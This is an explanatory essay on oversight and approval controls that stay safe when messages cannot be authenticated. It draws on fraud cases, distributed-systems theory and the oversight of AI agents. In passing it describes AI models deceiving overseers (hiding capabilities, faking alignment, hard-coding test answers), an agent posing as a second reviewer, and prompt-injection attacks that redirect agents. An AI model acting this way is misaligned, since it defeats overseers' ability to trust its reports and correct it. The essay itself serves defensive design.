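# Designing oversight processes that remain safe when no message can be authenticated

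## Why an overseer may be unable to tell which messages are genuine

An oversight process is a set of rules about who may approve, correct or stop an action, such as a payment, a change to a computer system, or a step that an AI system proposes to take. The people who run the process often see only messages about the action, such as emails, phone calls, reports and requests for approval, and sometimes they cannot tell whether a message is genuine. Some rules limit the damage a false message can do even when nobody recognises it as false.

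Suppose a payments clerk receives an email at 4:40 on a Friday afternoon that appears to come from the chief executive. It says that the company is about to buy a competitor, that the lawyers need €480,000 in their client account before the bank closes, and that the clerk must keep the deal confidential. A minute later, someone who sounds very like the chief executive phones and repeats the request. The clerk has spoken to the chief executive perhaps three times in two years. The request may well be genuine, since companies do buy competitors and lawyers do hold money for them, but the clerk cannot tell from the email or the call.

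The clerk is invented, but this kind of trick is used in practice. In *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, Woollacott (2026) reports US charges against three people over a scheme that used deepfakes, meaning synthetic voice and video, to impersonate executives and lawyers.

### Three ways a message can mislead

The clerk would naturally check where the email came from. This is authentication, which means establishing that a message comes from the party it claims to come from and that nobody has altered it. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines it as "assurance of the source and integrity of information". Authentication doesn't establish whether the message is true or whether it would be wise to act on it.

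A message can mislead because its sender is forged, because a criminal has taken over the sender's real account, or because the real sender has fallen for a lie. Authentication was designed to deal with forgery. For most of email's history, for example, anyone could type the chief executive's address into the "From" line. The main defence is a standard called DMARC, and *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) defines its current version. A company publishes a record in the internet's directory of names, stating how it would like other mail servers to treat messages that misuse its domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. When an email arrives, the receiving server runs two older checks. SPF tests whether the domain's owner has authorised the server that sent the message, and DKIM tests a cryptographic signature that names a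 domain. A criminal can pass either check using their own domain, so DMARC also requires the domain that passed to match the one in the "From" line, either exactly or by belonging to the same organisation.

This stops a rather narrow kind of forgery. As Herr and Levine state, DMARC does not stop senders from using domains that look like the real one or a false display name, the "Jane Smith" that many mail programs show in place of the address. It also does not check the part of the address before the @ sign, so a pass ties the message to the company but not to any particular person there. Better tools could close these gaps. For example, the company could give the chief executive a personal signing key and discard every payment instruction that lacks the signature. If that system worked flawlessly, forged senders would no longer be a problem.

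Email authentication checks don't stop fraud through account takeover, because the message comes from the real account and passes them. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise*, a public notice of September 2024, describes the fraud of that name (BEC), in which a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or adviser, or takes over that person's account, to have a payment made or redirected. According to the notice, the criminal frequently gets into a legitimate account by trickery or computer intrusion. IRONSCALES's *DKIM Pass, SPF Pass, DMARC Pass* describes a case in which attackers broke into a nonprofit's email system and sent a phishing message from it that passed all three checks. IRONSCALES sells email security and has an interest in such stories, but DMARC's design would lead one to expect this result.

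Perfect authentication would stop every impostor, but in practice a computer can only test for something the sender has, knows or is, such as a key, a password or a fingerprint. A criminal who takes over an account has usually obtained that very thing, or a session that the real owner had already opened. Stronger logins are worth having because they make takeovers rarer. Out-of-band checks, which confirm a request through a channel the requester did not supply, are also worth having. For example, a clerk can ring the chief executive on the number in the company directory. But a criminal who controls whatever the check relies on can still pass it.

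Suppose that the chief executive really did send the email. A man posing as the seller's lawyer has spent two weeks convincing her that the payment is legitimate. Her signature is valid, nobody else controls her account, and when the clerk rings back she confirms the instruction. Authentication does not prevent this fraud and may even help it, because a clerk who has completed every check has better reason to pay than one who has completed none. Herr and Levine note that a DMARC pass carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion about that message".

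### Judging the message, proving the source, limiting the action

The clerk might instead try detection, which means spotting a fake from signs in the message itself, such as an odd phrase or lips that move out of time with the voice. People are not very good at this. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants recognised 282 of 390 deepfake videos (72%) and wrongly called 82 of 390 real videos fake. They were about as confident when judging the fakes as when judging the real ones (average ratings of 3.56 and 3.57), so they could not have relied on their confidence to decide which videos to check again.

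People do worse on other material. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of photorealistic fake faces and cites five in which untrained people did little better than chance when the fakes were good. A meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), found only modest gains from brief training or feedback, so a training course seems unlikely to solve the problem. Fraudsters can also deceive people by email without a synthetic face. Of the 24,768 business email compromise complaints in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), only 135 mentioned AI, though victims may not always know when a criminal has used it.

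Even 72% would be of limited use in a payment office, because most instructions there are real. If one in a thousand were fake and the clerk judged exactly as well as the participants in the video experiment, the clerk would catch about 7 of the 10 fakes in 10,000 instructions. The clerk would also challenge some 2,100 genuine ones, which no office would tolerate for long. A clerk also has context, such as how the company normally buys things, but so does a criminal who has spent a month reading the chief executive's mailbox.

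A message-independent control is a rule that limits what can happen regardless of what a message says or who sent it. Unlike detection, which depends on the message's content, and authentication, which depends on its source, this control takes effect at the point of action, the place or system where someone carries the action out. For the clerk, that is the bank's payment system. If one person cannot release €480,000 there, it matters less whether the message was forged or how good the forgery was.

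Dual control requires at least two people to act before something can be done. The clerk enters the payment and a colleague in another office has to release it, so a liar must deceive both. How much protection this adds depends on whether the colleague checks the payment or trusts that the clerk has.

A mandatory delay is a fixed wait between approval and execution, during which someone can cancel. If the bank holds every first payment to a new account until the next working day, and a payment is approved on a Friday because of an email forged in the chief executive's name, she has the weekend to find out before the money is sent.

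Role separation divides the steps of an action (request, approval, execution, recording, review) among people who cannot perform each other's steps. For example, a clerk can pay existing suppliers but cannot add new ones to the system, and the person who adds suppliers cannot pay them.

These rules apply in the same way to a forged email, a stolen account and a chief executive deceived by someone posing as a lawyer. The deceived chief executive has the same weekend to discover the lie, though she may not. Genuine instructions are delayed just as long, so if the acquisition is real, the lawyers also wait until Monday. The rules are also easy to undermine. If the chief executive can waive the delay by email, the control again depends on a message, and a criminal can add a waiver to the forged email.

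### Overseeing an AI system

People who oversee AI systems face the same difficulty as the clerk, but with messages from a different correspondent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that an overseer typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. An overseer is therefore a person responsible for monitoring an AI system and approving, correcting or stopping what it does.

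The word "approving" makes this definition broader than the one in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), where the overseer stands outside the normal chain of decisions and can intervene without taking part in each one. Under that stricter definition, a person who must sign off on every action is part of the chain, not an overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* also denies that rubber-stamping a system's output is meaningful oversight. That seems right on any definition, because rubber-stamping provides neither of the things Gaube and colleagues say intervening requires, which are the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it.

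Writers on AI often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate them by timing and purpose. They define control as measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as programmed limits or a requirement that a person approve an action beforehand. Oversight, as they define it, happens after the event or through management and policy, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. For example, a rule that blocks a payment until two people have entered it is control, while an audit of last month's payments is oversight.

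Where a system ends and its oversight begins depends on how the system is described. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One manager might document it as a single system that includes a human, and another as a machine plus someone overseeing it. Under either description, oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control. Dual control, mandatory delay and role separation are controls in this sense, and Manheim and Homewood give a reason why overseers of AI need them.

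Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one indispensable part of oversight, and they suggest a simple measure of supervision, which is coverage times detection times remediation. In an invented example, overseers who review 90% of what a system does, notice 70% of the failures in what they review and correct 80% of those deal with about half of all failures (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50). If the system's reports conceal its failures so well that detection drops to 10%, the result is about 7%, and even reviewing everything and correcting every failure found would not raise it above 10%. A limit set in advance does not depend on anyone noticing the failure, but someone must be able to say beforehand what the system may and may not do. Manheim and Homewood think that is feasible for something like a fuel-injection pump, but doubt that anyone can yet do it robustly for the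 most advanced AI.

An AI system can mislead its overseers because they know much of its work only from what it writes, such as summaries of what it has done, reasons for the next step and requests for permission. A policy brief from the United Nations University (UNU) lists several forms of deception that researchers have already observed in AI models, including hiding capabilities, appearing aligned during evaluation and concealing reasoning. The brief attributes such behaviour to training that accidentally rewards it, patterns in the training data, and situations in which deception brings an advantage or helps a system avoid correction or shutdown.

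A report can also mislead without being a deliberate lie. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" to describe behaviour such as hard-coding answers in programming tasks, without necessarily implying intent to deceive, and warns that this behaviour could mislead users where success is hard to verify. A program with the expected answers hard-coded will pass its tests, so the message "all tests pass" is accurate, but an overseer who relies on it will approve a program that does not work.

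An AI agent with access to a company's email could in principle use all the methods of the criminals in the clerk's story. It could forge a sender, use a colleague's account, or persuade a colleague to make a request in good faith. A false report from the agent itself is slightly different, since the sender is genuine and nobody has deceived it. Authentication doesn't help here, just as it didn't with the duped chief executive, because a valid signature proves only that the report came from the AI system, which the overseer already believed.

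Business email compromise is useful evidence because criminals have tried it many times against real approval procedures, and the losses are recorded. Losses in complaints to the FBI came to a little over $3 billion for 2025 alone. Researchers can therefore study where the procedures failed and how much the failures cost.

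## What can be guaranteed without authentication, and what must still be trusted

A rule that protects people from false messages has to work against the worst message anyone could send, since a criminal will look for that one. Let m stand for all the messages that reach an office in a day, genuine or forged, and L(m) for the money the office loses as a result. The safety goal is

L(m) ≤ B for every possible m,

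where B is a limit the company chose beforehand. If the bank pays out at most €10,000 a day from the account the clerk uses, B is €10,000. A criminal who fools the clerk for a whole working week gets €50,000, which is a lot of money, but the company can decide in advance whether it could bear the loss. Detection gives no such limit, because the one fake that a clerk misses may be the one for €480,000.

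OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI agents. Prompt injection means planting instructions in a web page or email to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI argues that spotting such content has become as hard as spotting a lie, and suggests limiting what a successful lie can achieve. Its example is a customer-service agent, human or AI, who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so a separate system caps the refunds a customer can receive.

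*Bounded Agents* (2026) works out a limit on the damage possible when AI agents pass tasks on to other agents. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, the chain of agents has a ceiling on its total score, and each agent inherits the amount already used by the agents above it. If the ceiling is 0.5 and 0.3 has been used, an attacker who takes over the next agent can reach only resources that score 0.2 or less. This protection depends on accurate scores, because the attacker could still reach the customer database if someone had scored it 0.1.

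A limit can also count the wrong thing. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent may send one message per run. The agent reads Alice's calendar and a reset code, then opens an email from an attacker. It is supposed to reply with the calendar if the email is a meeting request, but hidden instructions make it send the reset code instead. The agent has kept to its limit, but the attacker has the code and the agent can no longer send the calendar. If the agent sends the calendar before it opens the email, the attack fails because it has no messages left. So L has to measure harm, not the number of actions, and it should include the harm an attacker does by blocking genuine actions.

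Dual control, mandatory delay and role separation don't by themselves limit the size of a loss. A two-person rule guarantees that no payment is sent until two people have acted, but if a criminal fools both of them, the loss can be as large as the account balance. Any limit on losses from the rule depends on an assumption about people, such as that no criminal will fool both approvers at once.

### Why noninterference is too strong

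*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a stricter goal called noninterference. One group of users, G, does not interfere with another group, H, if H would see exactly the same output when the system is rerun with G's commands deleted from the full history of commands. This must hold for every possible history.

One use of this is secrecy. Nothing that users with top-secret clearance do should change what other users see. An overseer cares more about integrity. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, gives the usual integrity rule that untrusted data should not influence actions that need trusted inputs.

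Goguen and Meseguer meant their approach to cover manual systems as well as computers, so the system can be the whole payment office, including the clerk. If G is everyone who can email the office and H is the people who read the bank's ledger, noninterference means the ledger would look the same if no email had ever arrived. This rules out payments caused by forged emails, but also payments caused by genuine emailed invoices.

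That would meet the safety goal with B at zero, assuming the office does no harm when left alone, but the office would be useless. It cannot make an exception for real suppliers, because it would have to know which emails came from them. Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach does not address user authentication. Overseers of AI have the same problem, since they need reports and requests to be able to trigger actions.

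Designers of AI agents have looked for something in between. *APEX* (2026) notes that an agent summarising a web page has to depend on that page. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that an agent's decisions should depend only on the task-relevant parts of untrusted data. This would protect an agent that reviews papers from a hidden instruction to give a good review. It would not help with a false account number on an invoice, because the agent needs the account number for its task.

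Another option is to restrict either what the agent reads or what it can do afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares two such designs. In CaMeL, the agent's plan cannot depend on what it finds along the way, much as if a clerk had to decide on the day's payments before opening the post. In FIDES, the agent may look at untrusted data, but doing so restricts its later actions, so a clerk who opened the post might no longer be allowed to make payments.

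*Trident* (2026) measures the influence of untrusted content in bits and lets the operator cap it. Replaying earlier runs with GPT-4.1 showed an estimated drop in successful attacks from 4.1% to 3.1% under a 32-bit cap, while the agent's usefulness under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. But the cap does not limit losses, because a single bit is enough to decide whether the agent makes a payment.

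Noninterference does suit the limits themselves. No email should be able to raise the €10,000 cap or add someone to the list of approvers. Goguen and Meseguer describe a policy like this, in which only commands from a designated security officer can change the table of permissions.

### Three parties and one liar

Assuming that at most one approver is dishonest or deceived leaves open how many such people a group can tolerate. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) answered this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* for groups whose members must reach the same decision by sending one another messages. In their story, a commanding general sends an order to some lieutenants, and the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave.

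Suppose there are two lieutenants, Ana and Ben, and nobody can sign anything. The commander tells Ana to attack, and Ben tells her that the commander told him to retreat. Either Ben is lying or the commander gave two different orders. If Ben is lying, the commander is loyal and Ana has to attack. She can't tell the two cases apart, so she has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, if the commander tells Ben to retreat, Ben has to retreat whatever Ana says. A treacherous commander can therefore make Ana attack while Ben retreats. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they cite a rigorous proof.

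Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander told them and follow the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same choice. In general, n parties can tolerate m traitors only if n is at least 3m + 1, so one traitor requires four parties and two require seven.

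Signatures remove this limit. Ben can no longer invent an order, because it would need the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants will find out when they compare them. The loyal lieutenants can then agree no matter how many traitors there are.

Even the unsigned version relies on some authentication. Lamport et al.'s "The Byzantine Generals Problem" assumes that the recipient of a message knows who sent it. In practice, this requires fixed lines between computers, so that a faulty machine cannot impersonate a working one. Ana therefore knows that she is talking to Ben, even if she doesn't know whether he is telling the truth.

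The 3m + 1 rule applies to the generals because they have nobody reliable to count the votes. A payment office can cope with one crook using fewer than four approvers if the bank collects the approvals and counts them honestly. Two approvals are then enough to ensure that at least one came from an honest person, and m + 1 are enough for m crooks. A crook could still block every payment by refusing to approve it, so an office worried about that could appoint three approvers and require any two.

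### One person with several names

These calculations depend on the number of people, but a computer can only count names. *Byzantine agreement with homonyms* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2013) studies groups in which several members share a name. Even if every message arrives on time, a group with one traitor needs at least four different names, so a hundred members who share three names cannot reliably agree. If all the members are anonymous, a single traitor makes agreement impossible. A stolen key has a similar effect to a shared name, because other people can't tell the thief from the owner.

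An attacker can also use several names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that in a large network of strangers, nobody can realistically prevent this without a central authority that ties each name to a different participant. If every newcomer must instead solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, someone with ten times the power of the weakest participant can still pass as ten people. If newcomers can solve their puzzles at different times, one computer can solve them one after another for any number of names.

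Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a network accepts anyone with three vouchers, three dishonest members can vouch for any number of invented ones. Even a lone attacker with a weak computer can get false identities accepted if the honest members test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members and a rule of five vouchers, the attacker can show a different name to each of 20 groups of five and have all 20 identities accepted.

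Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, but a company can meet its employees, so it can act as the central authority itself. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, ensuring that each participant has only one identity requires a manual or in-person process in practice. This could slow down a huge network, but hardly a company with six approvers.

A company may, however, rely on some other authority without realising it. Douceur warns that an apparently unrelated change can then undermine the system. For example, an office that treats two email addresses as two people relies on whoever creates its mailboxes. An employee who can set up a second address can approve the same payment twice. The second approver may also not be a person. In one case, an AI agent posed as a second reviewer.

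### Splitting the honest parties

*Secure Computation Without Authentication* (Barak, Canetti and colleagues, 2005) studies a setting without even the generals' fixed lines, where an adversary can change or replace any message without the recipient noticing.

Suppose the clerk and a colleague confirm each payment with each other by email, and a criminal controls the mail server. The criminal poses as the colleague to tell the clerk that the supplier has confirmed the account number, and as the clerk to tell the colleague that the chief executive approved the payment in person. Both employees follow the procedure correctly, but each is corresponding with the criminal, and neither can tell this from the messages.

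With more people, the criminal can divide them into separate groups and run the procedure with each group, playing the part of everyone outside it. This works even if nearly everyone is honest. If five people vote and the criminal isolates them all, each person sees their own vote and four from the criminal. Barak and colleagues conclude that agreement is impossible under these conditions.

They also proved that participants can stop the criminal from doing anything worse. In their protocol, each participant creates a signing key and sends everyone else the key for checking its signatures. Each participant then signs the full list of keys they have received, and continues only if the signatures they receive from the others are for the same list. If the criminal swaps some of the keys, the participants' lists differ, which divides them into groups. The criminal cannot change the groups later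 or interfere with messages between honest members of the same group. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, but the protocol needs no keys or passwords shared in advance.

The participants gain session authentication, which means the clerk can know that a whole conversation is with the same party, but not who that party is. To find that out, the clerk needs something from outside the conversation, such as a key that a colleague handed over in person. Barak and colleagues note that it is impossible to build authenticated channels out of unauthenticated ones.

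Counting approvals is meaningless unless whoever counts them knows that they come from different people. Two emails that say "approved" could come from two colleagues, from one colleague with two addresses, or from a criminal impersonating both. Requiring ten emails would not help, because one person could send all ten.

### What people must trust at the point of action

The bank can avoid much of this trouble by collecting approvals directly from the approvers instead of accepting the clerk's word that a colleague agreed. The company must then trust a few things at the bank's end.

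The list of approvers or their keys must still be trusted. Whoever maintains it has to make sure nobody appears on it twice and promptly cancel lost or stolen keys. For role separation, the list also has to record what each person may do. Otherwise, the clerk who enters a payment could also release it.

A mandatory delay also depends on a clock. If a criminal can set the bank's clock forward by three days, the delay over the chief executive's weekend ends immediately. Lamport and colleagues also needed clocks, because a general can detect a missing message only by waiting a fixed time for it. They found that keeping many clocks synchronized when some of the computers are faulty is as hard as the generals' problem itself. A single clock at the point of action avoids that difficulty. A cancellation must also be able to reach the bank during the delay, and a criminal who controls the company's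 email may be able to block it.

The device that executes the action must apply the rules to every way of carrying it out. The guarantee in *APEX*, for instance, covers only actions that go through registered interfaces. If a bank requires two approvals on its website but accepts telephone instructions from one person, a criminal can avoid the second approval by telephoning.

Approvers also need to see what they are actually approving. The proofs in *PerMIT* (2026) about protecting an AI agent's memory from untrusted content assume "faithful displays", correct labels for where data came from, and storage that nobody can alter. The display assumption matters because approvers with genuine keys have authorised the wrong transaction after seeing false content.

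The company does not have to trust whoever proposes the action. *APPA* (2026) applies this principle to AI agents. The language model may propose anything, whether because of an attack or its own mistake, but it "cannot manufacture authorization". An email in the chief executive's name cannot authorize the action either, provided the bank treats it only as a proposal.

### Does this only move authentication somewhere else?

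A sceptic could object that this argument is circular. The company adopted a two-person rule because the clerk couldn't authenticate emails, but now the bank has to authenticate the two people.

The objection is correct that some authentication is still necessary, and the result of Barak and colleagues implies that no exchange of messages could replace it. But the task is now much smaller. Suppose an office receives 10,000 payment instructions a year from 600 suppliers, and six employees can approve payments. To authenticate every instruction, the office would need a reliable way to recognise 600 companies, whose staff and bank details keep changing and whose computers it does not control. The bank needs to recognise only six keys to authenticate the approvals. The company can hand these out in person, without a deadline, and may need to change the list only twice a year. Barak and colleagues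 noted a similar difference on the internet in 2005, when most servers could be expected to have a certificate for digital signatures but it was unreasonable to require one from every client.

The bank's task is also easier, because it only needs to check whether two of the six keys approved the payment, not whether the company is really buying a competitor or the lawyer is really a lawyer.

The drawback is that a mistake about the list can do much more damage than a mistake about one email. A criminal who gets one false name onto the list has one of the two approvals needed for every later payment, and a criminal who gets two on can approve payments alone. The list therefore needs at least as much protection as the payments. If an approver can replace a lost key by ringing the helpdesk, a criminal can try the same, and the company again depends on someone recognising a voice on the telephone.

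## How business email compromise defeats payment approval

Many companies that lose money to business email compromise already have rules about who may approve a payment. The criminals rarely need to attack the bank's computers, because they can persuade an employee to make the payment.

The FBI received 24,768 BEC complaints for 2025, with reported losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud caused larger total losses. BEC losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024, so they have not changed much. Victims sent most of the money by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

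The 135 BEC complaints that mentioned AI account for just over $30 million, about 1% of BEC losses, and the true figure is probably higher. The FBI's warning about undercounting concerns investment scams, where it thinks many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports a warning that the AI figures as a whole could be too low. But even if AI-related BEC losses were ten times the recorded amount, about 90% of BEC losses would not have involved AI.

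### A fake executive and a fake lawyer

*A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) lists several kinds of BEC, including payment requests from a fake executive, from an employee's hijacked account and from a fake lawyer with an urgent problem. Criminals often use the executive and the lawyer together. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described how they do this in an October 2018 report on its investigation of nine listed companies that had fallen for BEC. *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, by Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues, summarises the pattern.

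The criminals start by choosing an employee, who in the SEC's cases was typically in the middle ranks, rarely dealt with the impersonated executive, and would not normally have worked on such a deal. Such a person may be able to get a payment made, but doesn't know how the executive writes or which deals are under way. A company can't easily hide who works in its finance department, but it can limit what each employee can do alone, so that deceiving one of them isn't enough to get a payment made.

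The fraudster next sends an email posing as an executive. *New SEC Cyber Report Puts Spotlight On Accounting Controls* (Garvey, Davis-Denny and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an invented company whose domain is forevernet.com. An email that appears to come from its finance chief arrives from forevemet.com, with an "m" in place of the "rn", late on a Friday just before a long weekend. DMARC does not stop look-alike domains. A rule that no payment may be started by an email request would stop the fraud here, provided executives have another way to request payments and use it.

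The attacker asks for secrecy and speed. According to Akin Gump's *SEC Warns Companies of Potential Internal Accounting Control Violations*, the email in every fake-executive case the SEC described told the employee to keep the request from others at the company because the deal was confidential. Some emails also mentioned SEC scrutiny to discourage questions. Secrecy keeps the employee from consulting colleagues who might know there is no deal, and a deadline leaves little time to reconsider. Real acquisitions are also confidential and urgent, so neither trait proves fraud. Dual control makes the secrecy harder to keep because a second person has to hear about the payment, and a mandatory delay overrides the deadline. Neither safeguard works if the company exempts confidential or urgent deals.

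The executive's email then refers the employee to an outside lawyer, who explains where to send the money. The emails generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, but the contact details led to an accomplice. An employee who looked the lawyer up online would find a real person and might take that as confirmation. The lawyer appears to confirm the executive's story, although the same criminals play both roles, and answers questions that the employee might otherwise have asked the executive. An out-of-band check works well here. The employee can find the law firm's number independently, ring the switchboard and ask for the lawyer by name.

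The lawyer gives the details of a foreign bank account. If one employee can both add an account to the payment system and pay into it, the criminals need to deceive only that employee. Under role separation, someone else has to add the account and can ask who owns it. The bank could also hold the first payment to any new account.

The company must then approve the transfer. A second approver who knows which acquisitions the company is planning may well refuse, but one who knows only what the first employee passes on may find the story of a confidential deal, a lawyer and a deadline just as convincing as the first employee did. The criminals can also write to several approvers at once, as they did at the software company Medidata. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards together.

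A cap on payments works even when the approvers are deceived, but it has to cover the total over a period. One of the nine companies made 14 wire payments totalling $45 million over several weeks and stopped only when a foreign bank alerted it (ThinkAdvisor, 2018). The payments averaged about $3.2 million, so a limit of $5 million per payment might not have stopped any of them. A limit of $5 million per month would have prevented most of the loss.

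Once the money arrives, the criminals quickly move it through foreign accounts in the names of shell companies or invented people. The nine companies had specific information about the accounts that received their money, but together they failed to recover nearly $100 million. Approval rules cannot help at this stage, although banks and police can sometimes freeze the money if they are told in time.

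### Changed bank details on a real invoice

In the SEC's other group of cases, the criminals posed as suppliers rather than executives. They broke into real suppliers' email accounts and joined conversations about real orders. They asked the customer's purchasing staff about orders and invoices, then requested a change to the supplier's bank details and attached doctored invoices showing the new account. The purchasing staff passed the request to the accounting staff who kept the supplier records, and the company paid a genuine debt into the criminals' account.

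This is harder to spot than a secret acquisition because nearly everything about the payment is true. The company did order the goods, the amount is right and the supplier is waiting for the money. A second approver can check the invoice against the order and the delivery note and find that all three agree. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026), one respondent described a scammer who took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent entirely bogus invoices, which still went through the normal process "with all approval steps". The scammer also asked to change the bank details, and someone entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it.

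A control is therefore most useful when a supplier's bank details are changed. The company can require two people to alter the supplier's record, and have one of them first call the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived. Dividing the work between departments doesn't achieve this by itself. In the SEC's cases, purchasing and accounting each did their own part, but the accounting staff received the criminal's request from a colleague they had reason to trust. Each department could easily have assumed that the other had checked.

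A short delay also helps less against a fake supplier than against a fake executive. The chief executive whose name is on a forged email may hear about it over the weekend, but a supplier won't miss a payment until it is overdue. One of the nine companies paid eight invoices totalling $1.5 million over several months, and found out only when the real supplier complained, according to ThinkAdvisor. A company could find out sooner by telling suppliers whenever it changes their bank details on file. It would have to telephone or write by post, because a criminal who controls the supplier's mailbox would read an email first.

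### Nine companies with rules on paper

The nine companies were in industries as varied as machinery, energy and financial services. Each lost at least $1 million, and two lost more than $30 million. According to Mondaq, they already had the usual procedures, including levels of authorisation for payments, management approval for outgoing wires and checks on changes to supplier records.

The SEC's report, summarised by Treasury News Network, describes how payment approval failed at two of the companies. The first company required two people to authorise a wire payment, but an employee told unqualified subordinates to sign off on the payments. At the second, an employee misunderstood the authorisation matrix, the table of who may approve what. Only the chief financial officer had the authority to approve the payment.

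More than one person acted at the first company, but the subordinates had no authority to approve wires and were following an instruction from the person the criminals had already fooled. The criminals therefore did not need to deceive anyone else. At the second company, the limit depended on an employee reading a table correctly.

A bank that held its own list of approvers and their limits could have refused the payments in both cases. The subordinates would not have been on the list, and the system would have held the payment until the chief financial officer approved it, regardless of how the employee read the matrix. This assumes the list was right, but a busy office might well have given the subordinates approval rights to cover for holidays.

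The SEC took no enforcement action. According to Goodwin's *SEC Report Cautions Public Companies on Internal Controls and Cybersecurity Risks* (2018), it offered only general advice to review how payments are authorised, accounts reconciled and supplier changes verified, and to train staff about the threat. White & Case, another law firm, wrote more bluntly that readily available, inexpensive controls could have stopped the frauds.

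Downes and colleagues report the SEC's view that the schemes often worked largely because employees did not understand the procedures or did not follow them. That is a good argument for training, but also for rules that employees don't need to remember. Goodwin repeats the SEC's point that controls are effective only if employees implement and follow them. This is less true of a payment system that will not release a wire until two listed people have approved it than of a rule in a manual, although someone still has to set the system up and resist requests to switch the rule off.

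### The Arup video call

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the London-based engineering and design firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, purportedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He at first dismissed it as phishing, according to the AI Incident Database, but stopped doubting after he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. Within a week he had made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million, according to Fortune, 2024) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters.

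The employee was the only real person on the call. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that, according to a police superintendent, the scammers had found video and audio of the other participants on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. They had recorded the videos in advance, so there was no real conversation. The scammers asked the employee to introduce himself, gave him orders and ended the call abruptly. They also contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable. The Standard reports that they also told other employees to attend the meeting.

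The employee distrusted a written message, but understandably changed his mind after he had apparently seen and heard the person who sent it. However, the scammers had supplied the channel for the call, so it was in effect a second message from the same source rather than an out-of-band check. The other faces on the call added no real confirmation because the scammers controlled all of them, much as one attacker can control many names on a network. Contacting headquarters revealed the fraud, but by then he had sent the money.

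Little is public about which approvals the transfers needed, so it isn't clear whether the scammers got past a second approver or whether Arup required one. If the five accounts were new to the company, two controls would have helped whatever the employee believed. A hold on first payments would have given him time to speak to headquarters before any money left, and a weekly limit on payments to new accounts would have capped the loss.

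The South China Morning Post reports that an employee at another company in Hong Kong later lost about HK$4 million. She saw a fake chief financial officer on a video call and made several transfers the same day. Like the Arup employee, she verified the request only after sending the money, and then realised it was a scam. The Association for Financial Professionals' *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes a company where a deepfake "CFO" on a video call asked for an urgent payment via WhatsApp. The company had a "stop, think and ask" policy that required extra validation, and the fraud failed.

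### Callbacks, email checks and payee names

Most large companies have adopted defences against these frauds. In a January 2026 survey, the Association for Financial Professionals asked 465 corporate treasury staff which measures their organisations used against BEC and how well they thought the measures worked.

| Measure | Organisations using it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Policies to verify changes to invoices, bank deposits and contact details | 96% | 58% |
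| Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |
| Calling the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior management sign-off above a threshold | 94% | 52% |
| Controls against starting payments on the basis of emails | 91% | 53% |
| Passcodes known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |

Calling the payee, known as a callback, is the most common out-of-band check, and respondents rated it highest. It catches requests sent from a stolen mailbox or a look-alike domain, because the real supplier answers the phone and denies making the request. A callback's reliability depends on where the number came from. One respondent's company received new bank details from someone posing as a client, and the accounts staff "confirmed" them by calling the number in the email. The company was then lucky twice. Its system failed to update the details properly, so the first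 payment went to the real client. When the fraudster complained, the company sent a wire, which came back because the fraudulent account could not accept wires. Nobody spoke to the actual client until the wire came back.

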